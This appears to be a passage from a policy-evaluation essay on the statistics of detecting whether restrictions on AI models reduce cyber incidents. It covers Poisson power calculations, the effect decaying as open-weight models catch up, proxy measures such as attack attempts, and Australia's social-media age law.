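Suppose an evaluator expects 10 serious incidents a month without a restriction, and the restriction reduces them by 30%, to 7. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Over *t* months before the restriction and *t* months after it, the expected counts are 10*t* and 7*t*. The difference between the two counts has a mean of 3*t* and a variance of 10*t* + 7*t* = 17*t*.

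Evaluators usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. To be significant at the 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For it to pass that mark 80% of the time, the expected difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or 2.80 in all:

3*t* = 2.80 × √(17*t*)

*t* = 2.80² × 17 / 3² = 14.8

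The evaluator therefore needs about 15 months of counts on each side, with 150 incidents expected before the restriction and 105 after it. The time required depends heavily on how common the incidents are and how much the restriction reduces them:

| True fall | 1 incident a month | 10 incidents a month | 100 incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 months | 149 months | 15 months |
| 30% | 148 months | 15 months | 1.5 months |
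| 50% | 47 months | 4.7 months | 0.5 months |

These figures are optimistic. Incidents often cluster, as when one group attacks 20 hospitals in a week. If clustering doubles the variance, the 15 months become 30. Adding a comparison region with 10 incidents a month guards against trends that affect both regions, but it also adds chance variation, which raises the required time to about 32 months on each side.

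With a baseline of five years of earlier counts, the evaluator would need only about seven months after the restriction to detect the 30% fall. This works only if the old counts are comparable, with the same definition of an incident, a steady underlying rate and no change in how many incidents go undetected.

An AI restriction may lose its effect in less than seven months, because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a restriction reduces incidents by 30% for five months and then stops working because an equally capable open model is released, the average reduction over 15 months is only 10%, and the evaluator has about a 14% chance of detecting it. If the evaluator instead compares only the first five months with a five-month baseline, the chance rises to 37%. With a five-year baseline, it rises to 67%.

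The evaluator has to choose the five months without looking at the incidents, since picking the period with the largest fall in incidents would exaggerate the effect. The evaluator could specify in an analysis plan that the main period ends when an open-weight model first matches the restricted one on a named test.

### Outcomes that appear sooner

Evaluators who can't wait for enough incidents can measure something that happens earlier or more often, such as attempted attacks. If attackers make 2,000 attempts a month, evaluators could detect a 30% fall within days, but it is hard to know what that fall implies for harm.

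Suppose novices make 1,900 of those attempts and succeed 0.1% of the time, while experts make 100 and succeed 8.1% of the time. Together they cause 10 incidents a month. If a restriction stops 600 of the novices' attempts and none of the experts', attempts fall by 30% but incidents fall by only 6%. Recording who makes the attempts, or how skilled they are, would reveal that the restriction stopped only novices' attempts.

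The Australian law shows how a measure can be less informative the further it is from the harm. HeadTopics reports that platforms deactivated more than 4.7 million accounts within a week of the law taking effect. One child can have several accounts, so this figure is a poor measure of how many children lost access. Three months later, the share of children with an account had fallen by a fifth and the share using the platforms by a twentieth. None of these figures measures whether children were safer, and eSafety says some longer-term outcomes could take five to ten years to emerge.

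The cost of evasion is another early measure. If the price of a resold account rises from $50 to $500, the restriction may have made accounts scarcer, or more people may want one. The number of accounts sold would help distinguish the two explanations, since scarcity should reduce sales and higher demand should increase them.

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders fix vulnerable systems. If they fix 10% of the remaining systems each month, a three-month delay leaves attackers with about 73% of the targets they would have had without it.

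An evaluator who relies on an early measure, such as the number of attempts, needs evidence that restrictions which change it also change the harm, and by roughly how much. A correlation between attempts and incidents isn't enough, because a restriction may stop the attempts least likely to succeed. Results from several earlier restrictions would be better evidence. If attempts fell by 30% after those restrictions and incidents fell by 5% to 25%, the evaluator could expect a fall in incidents within that range from the next similar restriction.

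The early measure is also reliable only if the restriction has no large effect on harm that the measure doesn't capture. For example, if skilled attackers move to a better tool, attempts with the restricted model could fall while incidents rise. Evaluators should therefore keep counting incidents even when there are too few for a firm result, because a clear rise would show that the early measure was misleading.
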